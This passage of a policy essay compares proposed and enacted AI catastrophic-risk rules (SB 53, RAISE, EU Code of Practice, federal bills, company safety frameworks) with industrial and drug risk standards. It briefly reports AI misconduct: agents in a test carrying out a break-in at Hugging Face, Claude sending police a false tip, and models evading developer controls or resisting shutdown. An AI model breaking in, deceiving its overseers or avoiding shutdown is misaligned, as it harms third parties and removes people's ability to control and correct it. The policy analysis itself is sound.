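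Regulators may have to make their own risk estimates. Companies know most about what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences, so neither can estimate the risk well without information from the other. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that the same organisation should not help a developer and later audit it. Some thought developers should build the basic risk model and independent evaluators should challenge it.

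This problem also arises without numerical limits, because a company can choose an easy test to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. But outsiders can repeat a test much more easily than they can check a guess about how many terrorists would use that ability.

### Lives lost through delay

Nobody benefits from a model while it is awaiting approval, and people may die because a medical discovery comes later. GovAI estimates that AI that gives bioterrorists substantial help would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. If safeguards would prevent nearly all of them, releasing the model three months before the safeguards are ready would cause about 3,000 expected deaths. The delay is worthwhile if releasing the model three months earlier would save fewer people than that.

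The calculation depends on something improving during the delay. A three-month delay could save thousands of people if it is used to build better safeguards, but would save very few if it is spent waiting for paperwork. A delay also achieves less if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Benefits are hard to measure too. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured the industry's benefits by its revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a company may earn little from a scientific discovery that saves many lives.

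HSE's upper limits make almost no exceptions for benefits, which is the strongest reason not to copy its benchmark directly. At slope −1, the one-site limit would forbid the safeguarded AI system in the influenza scenario even if the system saved 100,000 people a year. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators consider the benefits when they set the limit, which would probably make it much higher than HSE's. Companies could not later use those benefits to justify exceeding it.

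### Does ALARP solve the problem of infinite harm?

Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper about how developers should argue that their AI systems are safe, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that the severity of the end of humanity "would appear to be infinite", so even a negligible probability of it gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule eases this difficulty, because it lets a developer stop reducing the risk at some point.

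To apply the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", somebody has to decide what a reduction in risk is worth. If extinction is infinitely bad, reducing its probability by one in a trillion is worth an infinite amount, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer would have to keep spending for ever, or never release the system.

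ALARP works only if the harm has a finite value. Counting just the eight billion people now alive, at the American figure of $8 million each, gives:

- value of preventing extinction: 8 billion × $8 million = $64 quadrillion
- value of reducing its probability by 1 in a million: $64 billion
- value of reducing its probability by 1 in a billion: $64 million

A company or government could compare these amounts with the cost of a safeguard. Counting future generations would make the amounts much larger, though still finite if humanity's future is finite. But they would also need to know whether the safeguard reduces the probability by one in a million or one in a billion, and no current method can distinguish the two.

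HSE applies ALARP only to risks below its intolerable level, so the rule also requires somebody to set a ceiling first and can't be used in place of one.

Someone also has to decide when the risk is low enough to accept. Feakins and colleagues expect regulators, users and developers to settle how much risk to tolerate, but they leave the decision to accept a remaining risk to its "owner", the person or organisation responsible for it. In Britain, a factory owner who accepts such a risk has to satisfy HSE. An AI developer that made this decision alone would be accepting a risk of death on behalf of everyone else.

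## Which standard do current laws, bills and company policies apply?

Under most of the rules now in force, an AI developer makes that decision alone, though it may have to publish its reasons. None of these rules states a maximum probability of catastrophe, and neither do the main bills before Congress, as far as their published summaries show. The rules and bills use words such as "material", "acceptable" and "imminent", and differ mainly in who applies those words and who has the burden of proof.

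### Fifty deaths, with no frequency attached

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

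- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

HSE's benchmark for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 per year. SB 53 doesn't say how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so one lawyer could apply the word to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and another could require at least 1 in 100.

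The act also doesn't forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also make violations less likely by committing to less in its framework.

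New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Legislators in both states first proposed stricter rules. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a California legislative document, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with the governor then removed the ban and adopted California's definition. After the dispute over SB 1047, state bills generally moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute.

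*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules by having companies disclose how they manage risk and officials check what they disclose. Ziosi and colleagues don't think it should be the final set of rules.

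California borrows its definition of harm from the field of major hazards, but it sets no limit on that harm and does not require a regulator to agree before release. The equivalent for drugs would be monitoring side effects after sale without requiring approval first.

### What companies must report, and when

California gives a company 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a reporting deadline would have started only then.

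Most kinds of critical incident under SB 53 also require actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by a loss of control. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under that exception, but METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. California might therefore have had no right to a report on the most serious precursor to an AI catastrophe on public record.

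Federal drafts have tried to fix this. In June 2026, a bipartisan House group released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its definition of a critical incident did not require actual harm but left out deception by the model, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that grew out of it in July, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and lists four triggers for them, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An analyst who wanted to score near misses, as the NRC does, would learn much more from reports like these.

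FPF also notes that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. If a model helped criminals commit 2,000 separate thefts of $1 million each, the $2 billion total could count as a catastrophe under the June draft but would not under the state laws. The July FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) returned to requiring a single incident, with the same death and damage figures as California's law.

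### Europe: developers write their own acceptance test

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has the most explicit procedure of any current rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a developer must:

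1. estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be
2. define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
3. explain why a model in a given tier, with its safeguards, is acceptable
4. leave a safety margin for error and for future changes
5. go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable

For biological weapons, a company might define one tier for models that help no more than a textbook does, a second for models that help trained biologists, and a third for models that let a novice make a dangerous virus. It might then release a model in the second tier if filters block most of the dangerous questions, and refuse to release any model in the third.

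The tiers are capability thresholds, so this part of the code resembles a hazard-based standard. A model that lets novices make a virus is in the top tier however useful it is to hospitals. But the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. One developer could accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic while another accepts no more than 1 in a million, and both could be following the procedure. The EU's AI Office can question a developer's reasoning, but it has no numerical limit to compare the developer's accepted risk with.

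Europe's incident rules are broader than California's. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They must report a serious breach even if it injures no one, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted.

### Washington: from voluntary review to approval in practice

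In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A framework for the reviews followed in August. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and dozens of other organisations complained to the Senate that companies' recent transparency commitments were "ultimately only voluntary" and asked for binding government standards.

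Review had become much less voluntary by December. Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as the Trump administration's current approach, although Congress has not passed a law requiring it. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

This is the closest the United States has come to Hinton's proposal, but a deadline for hiring auditors doesn't determine which findings should stop a release. The FDA's reviewers have no fixed limit either, but they can rely on published guidance and decades of past decisions. An approval practice that rests on a president's policy can also end when that president changes their mind or leaves office.

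Reviewers also need enough time and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for federal regulation, warns that mandatory evaluation works only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, can keep up with every release. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies.

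### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Three bills would put federal oversight into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The day before, three House members released a draft of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

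All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table uses Hashim and colleagues' comparison:

| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | A government licence | Meeting government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
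| Closest precedent | Drug approval | Nuclear regulation | Monitoring, with a power to intervene |

MONITOR is the closest to drug approval, because a company can't release a model unless the regulator explicitly approves it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. How strict a licensing rule is depends on what an applicant has to show.

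SAFE AI is closer to a hazard-based standard. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, which would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. A limit on growth doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and it would give people time to notice dangers that nobody had listed.

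In principle, the regulator could write a maximum probability into SAFE AI's safety standards, but the sponsors have so far described the test only in words. The outline that preceded the draft proposed emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). These powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until July 2028.

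SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent medium-sized accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent the largest ones, because a million deaths at $8 million each would come to $8 trillion, far more than an AI developer could pay.

FRONTIER would rely more on inspection. In the July version, licensed verifiers would examine large developers, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to a section-by-section summary from Trahan's office (2026). The text refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which describes a standard for the safeguards rather than for the risk that remains once they are in place. A very dangerous model with excellent safeguards might still be riskier than a harmless model with none.

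### Reasonable steps, kill switches and later licences

Senators discussed another test in September 2026. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that under this test, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm. Lawyers call this a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and that their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

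A duty of care resembles the ALARP rule, but without HSE's upper limit on risk. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, without giving safety the extra weight that ALARP does. Under a duty of care, a company that had taken every reasonable step could continue despite a remaining 1-in-100 chance of disaster, which HSE's limit would forbid.

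The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July, has a narrower aim. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). This is a hazard-like rule, similar to requiring an emergency shutdown system in a reactor, and inspectors could check compliance without estimating probabilities. A shutdown drill would be weaker evidence than it is for a reactor if the AI system was trying to avoid being switched off, and the switch would not work on a stolen copy.

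An older Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would delay choosing a standard. The government would first run a testing programme and then use the results to recommend certification and licensing rules, according to the text on congress.wiki. This is close to what Carpenter and Ezell proposed, and it carries the same risk that a catastrophe happens before the lessons are learned.

### Anthropic's draft: proving that the danger is imminent

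In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

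Independent evaluators would examine companies and their models, and would have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The company could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The severity figures are the same as California's, but the word "imminent" makes this a very different test. If an evaluator estimated a 1% chance that a model would contribute to an attack with more than 50 deaths in the next year, that would be 50 times the level HSE considers intolerable for a chemical site. Yet a court might well decide that the attack is not imminent because the chance is so low. Most of the catastrophic risks that worry experts are like this, with a low probability each year and no predicted date.

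The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, the opposite of what Hinton wants. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could release a model even if nobody knew whether it was safe, whereas the FDA can refuse a drug for that reason. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

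There is a reasonable case for involving a court. An official who can block any model on vague grounds could punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor, and a wrongly blocked model might have saved lives. But a court could guard against such abuse while applying a different test, such as whether the company had failed to show that the risk was below a stated level.

### What the companies promise

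Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. These frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, so they resemble hazard-based standards in form, but the company usually decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is much higher than California's 50 deaths. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

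The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, lists critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. Once a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A body inside the company then decides whether the safety case is adequate.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped that unconditional promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing in part that a careful developer who stops alone may leave less careful ones in the lead. The company now publishes regular risk reports instead, including the one that rates the risk from misaligned models as "low". Outsiders can't tell from that word whether the company means 1 in 100 or 1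 in 100,000.

In December 2025, before Anthropic's revision, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for unknown risks.

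The criteria partly reflect the evaluators' views. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that develops numerical methods for AI risk, and they think a risk tolerance should state a probability and a severity. Koessler and colleagues, who give such numbers a smaller role, might have given higher scores. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly.

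But vagueness is a problem even for someone who distrusts numerical limits. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, they found, three times the median, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness.

### Marginal risk

Several companies avoid an absolute limit by using marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline without it. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic would be 0.3% in a world without AI, is 1.2% with the models already on the market, and would be 1.3% after a new release:

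| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adds at most 0.2 points to a world without AI | 1.0 points | Fails |
| Adds at most 0.2 points to existing models | 0.1 points | Passes |
| Total risk stays below 1% | 1.3% | Fails, but the total was already too high |

The best argument for marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The last row shows a related problem with an absolute limit on total risk, which a company could fail to meet because of what its competitors had done. Drug regulators also compare a new medicine with existing ones, but a patient who switches to a new drug usually gives up the old one, while an attacker can try every model in turn. If each model's safeguards independently stop 90% of attackers, one model lets 10% through and five such models together let through 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, even though each company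 could truthfully say that its model was no worse than the others.

A baseline that includes existing models also rises with every release, as in the earlier example of 12 small increases. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this. Its test for biological and chemical weapons is how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline is fixed. However, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

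Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant companies adopt similar ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could let every company's standards slip together. The least careful developer would then set the level of risk for everyone without any company breaking its own rules.
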